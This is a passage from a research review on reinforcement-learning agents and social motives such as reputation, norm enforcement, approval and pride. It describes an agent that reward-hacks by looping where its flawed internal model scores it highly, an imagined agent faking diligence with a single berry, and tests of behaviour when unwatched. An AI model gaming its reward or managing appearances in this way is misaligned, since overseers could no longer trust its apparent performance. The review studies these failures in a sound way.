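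*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) returns to the same experiment and links this reward to competitive altruism, the theory that people compete to look more generous than their peers. But the formula isn't really competitive, because an agent gets the highest reward by cleaning exactly as much as the average, and slightly less by cleaning the most. This is closer to a fear of looking lazy than to a desire for status. The program also calculates the reward from the amount of cleaning, not from anyone's opinion. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that the model assumes everyone already knows cleaning is what counts.

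The researchers compared two conditions. In the identifiable condition, everyone had information on how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the human players looked alike to each other and saw only their own contribution, while the agents got poorer information about the others. They trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. They also recruited 120 people, who played seven two-minute rounds in each condition.

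| Group average | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking score (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The game had different settings for agents and people, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Being identifiable raised the points total by 78% for agents and 25% for people. Anonymous groups of people still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones, although Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation. People did care less about what others thought of their cleaning when they were anonymous, with their average concern falling from 4.03 to 1.82 on a seven-point scale.

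The agents and the people produced the same pattern, but anonymity hid the people from each other, whereas it made the comparison in the agents' own reward less accurate. McKee and colleagues describe this as leaving out players more than nine squares away, while Hughes and colleagues describe it as adding noise. In either case, an anonymous agent cleaned less because it had less accurate information about where it stood, not because it had worked out that others couldn't identify it. The researchers also trained separate agents for each condition, so no agent had the chance to behave differently when identifiable and when anonymous.

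Better information can also help a group even if its members don't care about reputation. Those who know who has just cleaned the river can tell whose turn it is. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for about 47% of the effect of identifiability on agents' points and 29% of the effect on people's points. The experiment didn't include agents that could see everyone's contributions but lacked the reputation reward, so it doesn't show how much visibility achieves by itself. Hughes and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that other rewards used in *Cleanup*, including the social influence reward, wouldn't reproduce the difference between conditions because they don't depend on players' identities.

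People's motives are hard to separate too. Players could give up 4 points to fine another player 40, so someone whose contributions others could see had a financial reason to clean as well as a wish to look good.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) left more for the agents to learn. They built in a reward for punishing the same things as everyone else, but they didn't tell the agents which behaviour was good or reward them for a good reputation.

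Each agent has a classifier, a network that looks at another agent and estimates the probability $\Psi$ that the group would punish it. The classifier learns from a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, and of whether it did. When an agent punishes someone, it receives

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } \Psi \geq 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if } \Psi < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

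and when it doesn't punish anyone, it receives nothing. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings unrelated to those in *Cleanup*. In most runs, punishing out of line with the group cost twice as much as punishing in line with it earned.

The punishment is a beam. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50 steps. An agent hit again while still marked is removed from the game for 25 steps and loses 10 points.

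In *Allelopathic Harvest*, agents plant and eat red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if the group concentrates on one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green, so they have reason to disagree about which colour to plant. All of them would also rather eat than plant. A second game is a version of *Cleanup* in which the river has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one of them.

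Norms formed through a bandwagon effect. Early in training, agents hit each other partly by chance and partly to drive rivals away from food. If they happened to hit agents of one colour a little more often, the classifiers learned this pattern and the built-in reward strengthened it. Agents then found they could avoid being hit if they planted the colour that the group did not punish.

The researchers ran the first game 20 times and the second 10 times, and compared the results with those of agents that had no such reward. In the berry game, the most common colour came to make up more than half of the berries on average, and in both games the agents earned more in total. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the other, so the higher earnings didn't come from punishing less. Some groups adopted a poor norm, settling on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

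This is the clearest example so far of agents learning to care about others' reactions because of their consequences. The agents get no reward for being approved of, and comply because punishment makes them lose time and points. But others would have punished less consistently without the built-in reward. Since "approval" in this study means only that someone had the chance to punish and didn't, the agents have a reason to avoid standing out but no reason to seek prestige.

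The agents can influence what others see. An agent takes on the colour of the last berry it planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is probably living off others' work. Since the colour doesn't show how much an agent has planted, an agent could pass for a hard worker by planting one berry of the right colour before going to eat. If agents learned to do this, they would be managing their reputation much as people do. The overall figures for planting and punishment don't show whether agents are doing this or working honestly.

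Vinitsky and colleagues compared the public record with a version in which each classifier learned only from punishments its own agent had observed. Groups with this more limited information did better than ordinary agents but worse than groups with the public record. Agents could see and punish each other in both versions, so the comparison tests the effect of how well they knew the norm, not the effect of being watched. The study did not compare visible agents with hidden ones.

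The researchers normally stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning, the group's earnings in their version of *Cleanup* rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stopped doing something, the classifiers got no more examples of others punishing it and stopped classifying it as wrong. An agent that internalised its standards from such a classifier could lose them in the same way. These agents used their classifiers only to judge others, so they had nothing like pride or guilt about their own behaviour.

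### What the agents would do unwatched

Testing whether an agent's good behaviour depends on an audience would require training it with others watching and then hiding it from them. None of these studies did that. The closest, the comparison by McKee and colleagues, used separate agents for the two conditions.

| Study | Concern for others' reactions | Behaviour when nobody watches |
|---|---|---|
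| Volkmer and Alsabah | Built-in need for company, none for reputation | Not tested |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Built in, as an external and an internal signal | Not reported separately |
| McKee and colleagues | Built in, as a penalty for differing from the average | Less cleaning when anonymous, by agents trained that way and by people |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Learned as a means of avoiding punishment, with a built-in reward for punishing | Not tested |

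For the foraging agents, the published weights at least allow a prediction. Suppose an agent that ate last finds food while it is alone. If it eats, it gets the food weight minus the internal weight, and if it holds back, it gets the internal weight. This leaves out the longer-term effects of each choice:

| Scenario | Reward for eating alone | Reward for holding back alone |
|---|---|---|
| One food source, closer to whoever ate last | 0.00 | 0.33 |
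| Two food sources | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| One food source, and one agent wins every clash | −0.15 | 0.29 |

When the other agent is there and trying to eat, holding back brings more immediate reward in all three scenarios. The agents with two food sources should therefore hold back only in company, while the others should tend to do so even when alone. But the programmer built a concern for sharing into all of them. An agent that behaves worse in private may therefore have a built-in social reward that depends on company, or may have learned to behave well as a means to something else. Good behaviour in private is also ambiguous, because the agent may be unable to tell that it is alone.

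The berry game would be a good place to run a proper test. The other agents would stay in the game but be unable to see or punish the agent being tested, which would get a clear signal that it is hidden. With learning switched on, an agent that had planted only to avoid punishment should plant less, while one that had internalised the norm should keep planting, even though it could now live off the others' work at no risk. Removing the other agents wouldn't work, because an agent on its own gets the full benefit of whatever it plants and so might go on planting for the berries.

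The human players in *Cleanup* would need the same kind of test. They kept cleaning when they were anonymous, possibly because they had internalised a duty to do their share, but they also needed a clean river to get any apples.

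## How approval from others could become pride

People feel proud of things nobody saw them do. Learning from praise doesn't easily explain this, because the value an agent attaches to a praised act should fade once the praise stops.

For a single act with nothing to follow it, the update rule from the start of the report becomes $V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and praise worth 1 point, the act's value rises from 0 to 0.88 over 20 praised trials. If the praise then stops, $r$ is 0 and the value falls to 0.11 over the next 20 trials. If the agent has learned by then to give itself the point, the value rises to 0.99 instead.

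Occasional praise is enough to stop the value from disappearing. If someone still praises one act in five, the value stays near 0.2, which may be enough to sustain the behaviour if it takes little effort. Some behaviour that looks internalised could therefore depend on occasional praise, as long as the agent can't predict which acts will be praised.

An agent can keep the full value without praise only if it treats being alone differently from being watched by people who don't praise it. The update rule treats the two cases alike, since $r$ is 0 in both. The agent could tell them apart if it learned separately what people praise and updated that knowledge only when someone was present.

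### An agent that learns to praise itself

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built an agent of this kind in *Value Internalization*. It moves around a five-by-five grid that contains three blocks and a green square. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward but none for turning on the spot. A caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches the green square, and then the program generates a new grid. If the green square is four steps away, the agent therefore gains about 0.22 points by going there when the caregiver is present and loses 0.18 when the caregiver is absent.

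The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. By then an ordinary agent, trained with the same PPO algorithm as the agents in *Chicken Coop*, had learned to find the square. Once the caregiver was gone, the agent's performance soon dropped to zero. This is the right response to its reward function, because an agent that gets no praise does best by never stepping forward.

The researchers then gave the agent a second network, which they call an internalized social reward model. While the caregiver is present, the agent stores the praise it gets and trains this network to predict it from the situation and the action. When the caregiver is absent, the network's prediction takes the place of the praise:

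$$U = R_e + P \cdot R_s + (1 - P) \cdot R_i$$

Here $U$ is the agent's total reward, $R_e$ is the cost of moving, $R_s$ is the caregiver's praise and $R_i$ is the network's prediction. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. Over ten runs, agents with this model kept reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

Switching off learning when the caregiver left could have achieved the same result. A second experiment tested whether the internal reward could also teach the agent something new. The agents trained with a caregiver on grids with one block, then spent another 6,000 episodes without a caregiver on grids with five. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compared them with a "frozen" agent, which kept the policy it had learned on the one-block grids, and an "oracle", which went on learning from the caregiver's real reward on the five-block grids. The score was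 the reward that the caregiver would have given over 100 new episodes.

Agents with the internal model did better than the frozen agent and came close to the oracle. Their gap with the oracle was not statistically significant, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in ten runs. Results were similar on a few hand-picked layouts, except one with four rooms, where every agent did about as well as possible.

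The internal model can carry over to new grids because it only has to evaluate one move at a time, which is easier than getting a whole series of moves right, as the policy must. Similarly, someone who has learned from a teacher what a good essay looks like can keep improving after the course ends.

### When the internal model is wrong

An agent that rewards itself can also learn behavior that nobody else wanted. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the usual data and then removed the caregiver. The agent's internal reward rose while the number of green squares it reached fell. In one example, it learned to move in a loop that the model scored highly, without reaching the square. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

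More praise made the model more accurate, and each doubling of the data cut its error roughly tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when a little more feedback would improve its internal model too little to justify the effort of giving it. But once the caregiver has gone, nothing corrects a bad model, so the agent can become steadily more satisfied with behaviour that nobody values.

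Another version of the experiment tested praise for helping. A boulder, which the first agent can pick up and move, blocks a second player's way to the green square. The caregiver praises the first agent when the second player gets there. The second player follows a fixed program, walking to the square if there is a path and otherwise standing still. When the caregiver left after 2,400 episodes, ordinary agents stopped helping, while agents with the internal model kept moving boulders in grids they hadn't seen before.

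Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" people get from doing good. Unlike Sequeira and colleagues' foraging agents, whose programmer decided which private acts earned an internal reward, this agent learned what to reward from the caregiver's responses. Its internal reward is an estimate of what the caregiver would have rewarded, which makes it the closest thing to pride in any of the experiments so far.

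### What the programmer still supplied

Praise counts as reward from the first episode, so these agents have an innate social drive. They learn which acts deserve praise, and how to keep rewarding themselves for those acts when no one is there to praise them.

The program also signals to the agent whether the caregiver is present, which affects how the agent would do in the extinction test. If the caregiver leaves, $P$ becomes 0, the internal model takes over, and the behaviour continues. If the caregiver stays but stops praising, $P$ remains 1 and the internal model stays off. The agent then receives only the penalty for moving and should unlearn the behaviour as an ordinary agent does. Any further training of the internal model would also teach it that the caregiver no longer values the square. The researchers tested only the first case. The agent never has to work out, as a person would,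 whether a silent audience disapproves or just isn't paying attention.

The method doesn't restrict what the caregiver can praise. A caregiver who praised an agent for beating others could presumably train it to keep trying to win even when nobody was watching and it had nothing to gain, though nobody seems to have tried this. That agent would want rank for its own sake, although it would have acquired that desire through a built-in reward for praise.

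Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe a misunderstanding that might have the same effect. A human caregiver would probably praise the helper for moving the boulder, without waiting for the other player to reach the square. Their agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal, because it can't distinguish praise for a useful step from praise for the result. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for coming first, when they want her to work hard, could conclude that rank is the goal.

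The agent also has no notion of credit. Its model scores a situation and an action, and the boulder always blocks the way, so the agent never has to distinguish its own help from good luck. Pride depends on that distinction, which is why people normally feel it after winning a race but not a lottery.

### Computational models of emotion

Some models of emotion define pride in terms of credit. The best known is the OCC model, named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, in which pride is approval of one's own praiseworthy act. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) lists several programs that use the model's variables to generate emotions, including FLAME and GAMYGDALA. In Ira Roseman's model, emotion also depends on where a person's attention goes. *Teachable Agent* (2015) gives the example of an exam, where students who focus on their own performance may feel pride or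 shame, while those who focus on the teacher who set the questions may feel appreciation or anger.

These definitions distinguish the runner from the lottery winner, but they assume a standard of praiseworthiness. An agent that applied one of these definitions would still need to learn what counts as praiseworthy and have some reason to care.

Models based on reinforcement learning have the opposite problem. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions are manifestations of reward processing, in particular of the error term $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ in the update rule. This ties emotion directly to learning, but the error is the same whether the agent earned its reward or got it by luck, so the error alone can't distinguish pride from joy. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes a model that adds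 four judgements to this kind of learning, none of which covers what anyone else would think: how sudden an event is, how relevant it is to the agent's goals, whether it helps them, and how much power the agent has over it.

*Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem* (Will, Rutledge and colleagues, 2017) adds other people's opinions to the equation and tests it on 40 volunteers. The volunteers uploaded a personal profile and believed that 184 strangers had rated it. The strangers belonged to four groups, which approved of the volunteers 85%, 70%, 30% and 15% of the time. On each trial, volunteers learned which group a stranger came from, guessed whether the stranger liked them, and then saw a thumbs up or down. After every two or three trials, they rated how good they felt about themselves.

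Self-esteem rose most after approval from the group that rarely gave it, and fell most after disapproval from the group that usually approved. The researchers' model was

$$\text{self-esteem}_t = w_0 + w_1 \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,t-j}\,(\text{approval received} - \text{approval expected})_j$$

plus random noise. Here $\gamma$ is a forgetting factor, separate from the discount in reinforcement learning. It averaged 0.65, so a typical thumbs up kept only about 12% of its effect five trials later, although people varied a lot. On average the model accounted for about a third of the variation in each person's ratings.

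Approval that a person fully expects adds nothing in this model. To keep feeling better than usual, they would need approval that kept exceeding their expectations, which might help explain why people who already have high status often want more. Low, Hopper and colleagues (2022) likewise argue that self-esteem depends on beliefs about how fast approval is changing.

But the equation doesn't explain lasting private pride. With no new feedback, self-esteem returns to the baseline $w_0$, which the researchers fitted separately for each person without investigating where it came from. The volunteers also did nothing to be proud of during the task, since the strangers were judging profiles the volunteers had written a week earlier.

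### An observer inside the agent

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to what private pride seems to require. It models a television game in which two players secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share the pot. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

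In the model, a player cares about money and fairness but also about what the audience will conclude from the choice. To work this out, the player imagines a rational observer who sees the choice and infers the player's values from it. In simplified notation, the expected worth of action $a$ is

$$U(a) = U_{\text{direct}}(a) + \sum_k \pm\,\omega_k\; \nu\big(\hat{v}_k(a) \times \text{pot}\big)$$

The term $\hat{v}_k(a)$ is how strongly the imagined observer would think the player holds value $k$, and $\omega_k$ is how much the player cares about giving that impression. The function $\nu$ makes each extra dollar count for less as the pot grows. In the model, players don't want to look greedy, so the sign is negative for love of money. It is positive for dislike of unequal outcomes.

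The model then compares the result with what the player expected and with what might have happened, and learns to translate these comparisons into 20 emotions. Houlihan and colleagues propose that a concern for reputation underlies pride and embarrassment. Money alone didn't reproduce people's predictions of what players would feel, and social concerns contributed to the predictions for nearly every emotion.

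The model was meant to explain how onlookers predict emotions, so the results don't show that players really feel this way. The player's concern for reputation is also built in rather than learned. A separate version of the model, for anonymous games, leaves out the imagined observer. For pride to persist in private, the player would have to keep consulting that observer after the real audience had left, and find the observer's good opinion rewarding.

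### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed how a brain might do both. He sketched the mechanism in 2024 and expanded on its effects in 2025 under the name Approval Reward.

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, starts from a division of the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything it contains from experience. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the innate drives. This creates a puzzle, because the innate part has no concept of "Xiu thinks I'm cute" and yet somehow has to respond to it with pleasure. Byrnes's solution has four steps:

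1. **Noticing a person.** Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and eye contact. Learned predictors extend this response to merely thinking about someone.
2. **Reading the person's feelings.** The brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily state. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is therefore one it associates with the other person. Predictors that learned from one's own feelings translate it into a simple signal, pleased or displeased.
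3. **Friend or enemy.** An internal setting determines whether the other person's pleasure is rewarding or unpleasant.
4. **Stakes.** A split-second rise in arousal, meaning alertness, makes the reaction stronger when the encounter seems important.

Roughly, then,

$$\text{reward} \approx \text{arousal} \times \text{friendliness} \times \text{the other person's apparent pleasure}$$

where friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. (The formula is a summary of the circuit and leaves out several of its details.)

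Byrnes argues that we come to like approval because of when the circuit is most active. This happens when somebody makes eye contact, turns towards us or says hello, and at those moments the person is usually thinking about us. The brain therefore learns to value people being pleased *with us* in particular, even though the formula doesn't depend on what the other person is thinking about.

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, sets out four rewards that follow from the same circuit:

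| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire one |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with them |

If this is right, the drive for approval is partly emergent, because the innate reward is a response to other people's pleasure, and experience directs it towards their pleasure in us. Someone whose circuit often responded to people who hadn't noticed them would grow up with more compassion and less desire for admiration. Byrnes predicts that people with naturally low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, because only direct attention affects them strongly. He says he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

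The circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes doesn't know where the neurons behind the friend-or-enemy setting are, and he describes his specific examples of social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He supports them with existing neuroscience and everyday observation rather than his own experiments. For example, he observed that his nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about admiration from a four-year-old who idolised him. This fits the idea that stakes matter, but many other theories would also explain it.

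### One reward and several motives

Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain several kinds of behaviour that can look like separate instincts. When people are generally glad to see someone, that person gets the reward for being liked and learns to seek prestige. When they are pleased or annoyed by something specific the person did, the person comes to want credit and fear blame. This can make people helpful, but it can also lead them to flatter others and hide problems. When people have opinions about how one should live, the reward encourages following their norms. On this view, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because they care much more about what the older teenagers think.

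Some writers think prestige is the real goal behind all of this, so that someone who brings a friend good news does it to rise in the friend's esteem. Byrnes thinks the friend's pleasure is rewarding in itself and any gain in prestige is a by-product. He concedes that the two accounts predict much the same behaviour. A devaluation test could in principle distinguish them, for instance by checking whether people still enjoy giving good news to a friend who will immediately forget who brought it.

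Approval Reward covers only status based on admiration. Byrnes attributes dominance to a second hypothetical circuit, a "drive to feel feared", which rewards signs of fear or submission in others. An agent with Approval Reward alone might want admiration without wanting anyone to submit to it.

### Can approval start the enforcement of norms?

Approval Reward also seems to explain why people punish those who break norms. If my friends admire honesty, they will think better of me for criticising a liar. A reader of Byrnes's work objected that Approval Reward can sustain this kind of punishment but can't start it. My friends will take my criticism as a sign that I value honesty only if they already know that people punish what they dislike. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, they couldn't have learned this, so I would gain no approval by criticising the liar.

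Byrnes answered with a two-step account. Conflict begins for reasons unrelated to approval. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to choose one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone sees many such conflicts and learns that when people think an action is bad, they get angry at whoever does it.

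Now suppose Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at a liar, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too. Carol expects this, and thinking about it gives her Approval Reward. Her anger began as a response to a spoiled dinner, but it has become a way to win Doris's approval.

The reader found this plausible, but wanted to know how the brain comes to treat someone less as a friend and more as an enemy, which Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out in detail. The berry game by Vinitsky and colleagues offers some support for the first step, since norms there grew out of hits unrelated to approval. But the second step relied on the built-in reward for punishing in line with the group, and nobody seems to have tested whether a reward for approval could replace it.

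### Imagined observers

Learned predictors can trigger the circuit when nobody else is there, so a person can get some Approval Reward just by imagining how a friend would react. Byrnes identifies pride with this experience. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans enjoys wearing them even when alone, because wearing them brings a faint thought of those friends' approval. Byrnes suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing.

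The observer doesn't have to exist, since people can care how they would appear to Jesus or to a cartoon character, as Byrnes points out in the 2026 post. A fan who tries to live up to a cartoon hero can't be doing it to gain the hero's favour, so this is pride as an end. Byrnes also says that the thought of someone catching him in a lie bothers him even when the other person wouldn't mind, while annoying someone with an honest disagreement hardly bothers him. He concludes that he isn't mainly afraid of disapproval and that honesty is part of how he sees himself. This is one man's introspection, but researchers could look for the same pattern in other people.

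Imagined approval should lose its effect if the brain treats it as a prediction that keeps failing, but Byrnes's 2024 sketch suggests why it might not. He proposes that predictors learn when a person attends to real input, and that the brain uses them during imagination without updating them. If this holds for imagined admirers, the brain doesn't learn from their absence. Imagined approval is protected in the same way in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent, whose internal model learns only when a caregiver is present to give or withhold praise.

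Byrnes is unsure how long pride can last without real contact. His 2026 post presents the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that people's behavior does deteriorate when they lose social contact, and suspects that imagined approval needs occasional real approval to sustain it. The optimist replies that if so, this may depend on some feature of the human brain that an artificial agent needn't share. On the pessimist's view, an agent with Approval Reward would eventually fail the extinction test, but more slowly than one that had merely learned the value of praise.

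The theory also has to explain why people do admirable things instead of just daydreaming about applause. Byrnes says that imagined approval is much weaker than real approval, but it also takes far less effort, so its weakness can't be the whole explanation. An artificial agent with the same reward function might find that daydreaming is an easy way to get reward, much as the agent with the undertrained internal model found its loop.

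### Two routes to what one takes pride in

In the 2026 post, Byrnes asks how Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, people Bob admires think knowing about wine is wonderful. He imagines their approval whenever he shows off his knowledge, and comes to take pride in it.

On the "desire-first" route, Bob simply loves wine. Byrnes suggests two ways in which this could turn into pride, which may work together:

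- Bob finds it exciting when other people are enthusiastic about wine, so he comes to admire them. Their approval then matters to him, and they would approve of a connoisseur.
- Bob's own delight in wine colours his sense of how a listener feels. He therefore experiences the listener as delighted, whatever the listener really thinks.

Byrnes illustrates the second with a boy who begs an adult to watch him beat the final boss of a video game. The adult tells him both before and after watching that he doesn't care, but the boy still beams with joy. Byrnes used to think people in such cases falsely believed that others shared their interests, a mistake that a clever enough agent would presumably correct. He now leans towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts that could persist even when the person knows better, but he is still unsure how it works.

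The two routes make different predictions about how closely people's pride follows what others value. Someone who took only the person-first route would be proud of whatever the people they admire value. Someone who took the desire-first route could be proud of a skill that nobody around them cares about. Sznycer and colleagues compared average pride with average valuation, so such people could exist even if the correlation in their data is strong. A better test would be to ask the same people how much they enjoy an activity in private, how much their friends value it, and how proud of it they are.

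General drives such as curiosity can also contribute to pride by the desire-first route. Byrnes thinks that an innate dislike of confusion can grow into pride in being honest and clear with other people, and he explains his own character this way. An artificial agent with both curiosity and Approval Reward might likewise become proud of finding things out, even if no one had praised it for that. But curiosity would only influence *what* the agent was proud of. On Byrnes's account, the agent would still need a built-in response to other people's feelings to feel pride at all.

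## When a search over reward functions favours caring about rank

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner wrote praise into their agent's reward function, so the agent found praise rewarding from its first episode. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 research agenda, points out that nature defines no reward function for living things, so evolution must have produced their preferences. A programmer can imitate evolution by searching over many reward functions and keeping the one that produces the most successful agents. A drive for rank could then appear without anyone choosing it or any agent learning it.

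### Scoring a reward function by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out a framework for such searches, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. They separate an agent's reward from its fitness, which is whatever the designer or evolution is selecting for, such as the amount of food eaten in a lifetime. The agent learns only from its reward. The optimal reward function is the one whose learners end up with the highest average fitness:

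$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\, \mathbb{E}_{h}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

Here $R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $E$ is an environment drawn at random from the distribution $P$, $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns in $E$ from reward $r$, and $F$ is fitness. The search works like this:

1. Choose a candidate reward function.
2. Put an untrained agent in a random environment and let it learn from that reward for its whole life.
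3. Measure its fitness.
4. Repeat this in many environments and take the average.
5. Do the same for the other candidates, and keep the one with the highest average.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three short corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, and the candidate rewards have the form

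$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second term therefore rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done recently.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on unfamiliar actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
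| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it kept expecting food where it had found some before, and got stuck. The best reward function kept it moving. A bird that could remember where it had just looked would have needed the extra reward less. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that intrinsic rewards make up for an agent's limitations.

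A second experiment shows how a selected reward differs from a learned value. Agents lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of their lives. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent more reward for opening a box than for anything else except eating. Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the foodless half, so they already knew how to open them when food arrived. A learned habit would have faded over those 10,000 steps. The search, like evolution, selected the reward for box-opening because it helped agents get food, but the agents found opening boxes rewarding in itself.

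### When rank would be worth rewarding

Rank could become an end in the same way, but only if some of the candidate reward functions included a term for rank, or for something close to it, and agents with that term did better than agents without it.

One reason they might do better is that the benefits of rank come too late for an agent to learn about them. Suppose that in the orchard, winning deference now brings an extra fruit 1,000 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that fruit is worth only about 0.00004 points now, so an agent rewarded for fruit alone has almost no reason to compete. The late fruit counts in full towards fitness, so a search could favour an immediate reward for winning deference.

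A drive for rank could also pay by changing what rivals learn. In *Chicken Coop*, an agent that presses on against one that yields gets 5 points and the other loses 2, while two that press on lose 10 each. Imagine an agent whose reward function deducts a further 9 points whenever it yields to a rival that presses on. Yielding now costs it 11, which is worse than a clash, so it always presses on. Ordinary agents learn to yield to it, and it gets 5 points each time. When two ordinary agents meet, one learns to yield, so they average 1.5 points each. If a fraction $x$ of a large population hates yielding, the average scores in actual game points are

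$$\text{hates yielding: } 5 - 15x \qquad\qquad \text{ordinary: } 1.5 - 3.5x$$

The first is higher until $x$ reaches about 0.30. A search that scored each agent on its own points would therefore favour this drive until about three in ten agents had it. This calculation assumes that agents can recognise their rivals and have had time to learn how each one behaves.

A search that scored pairs or groups on their total would not favour the drive. A pair gets 3 points in total whenever exactly one agent yields, whichever agent it is, but when two agents averse to yielding meet, they lose 20. Whether a search favours a concern for rank can thus depend on whether it scores agents individually or together.

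### Comparison with an aspiration level

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the optimal reward framework to ask why people get used to what they have and compare it with what they want. They searched over rewards of the form

$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $Q$ is the value the agent already expects from the action, and $\rho$ is an aspiration level. The second term captures habituation, because it shrinks as the agent comes to expect the reward. The third captures comparison.

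The agents lived in grids with one square of food, worth a point per step, along with poison and traps. The table gives the average task reward over a lifetime for the best agent of each kind. Lifetimes varied, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
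| 7×7 grid, agent moved to a random square after reaching food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7×7 grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13×13 grid, agent moved to a random square after reaching food | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helped mainly by making agents explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95 and full weight on comparison, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent soon rates the squares it has visited below those it hasn't, and moves on. Comparison also kept agents from staying too long at a spot after its food had moved. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying at the food forever is worth 100 points to an agent that gets 1 point per step, but only 5 to the comparing agent, which gets 0.05 per step. The comparing agent therefore gives up on the old spot much sooner when the food moves.

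Comparison hurt the agent when food was hard to reach. In a simplified version of the large grid, each meal sent the agent back to its starting square, which it had come to rate very badly. The agent therefore began to avoid the food, taking three steps instead of one to reach it from the adjacent square. Adding the expectation term prevented this, because a square that is no worse than expected stops losing value.

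In a separate task, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with nearly equal payoffs. Comparison didn't improve their choices and only lowered their own reward. When the payoffs drifted constantly, agents with a fixed aspiration level did worse than agents that made no comparison. Agents that raised their aspiration level at every step earned the most from the task but found it less and less rewarding.

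None of this amounts to a concern for rank, because each agent was alone and compared its reward with a number the designer had supplied or with its own expectations. The comparison term mostly subtracts a constant from the reward. This changes how the agent learns but, as Singh and colleagues note, not which behaviour is best. Dubey and colleagues suggest that an aspiration level could come from watching peers, but they say they did not model social comparison.

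Using a neighbour's reward as the aspiration level would create a new problem. An agent can't change a fixed level, but it could lower its neighbour's reward, which would benefit it as much as raising its own.

### Neighbours as a measuring aid

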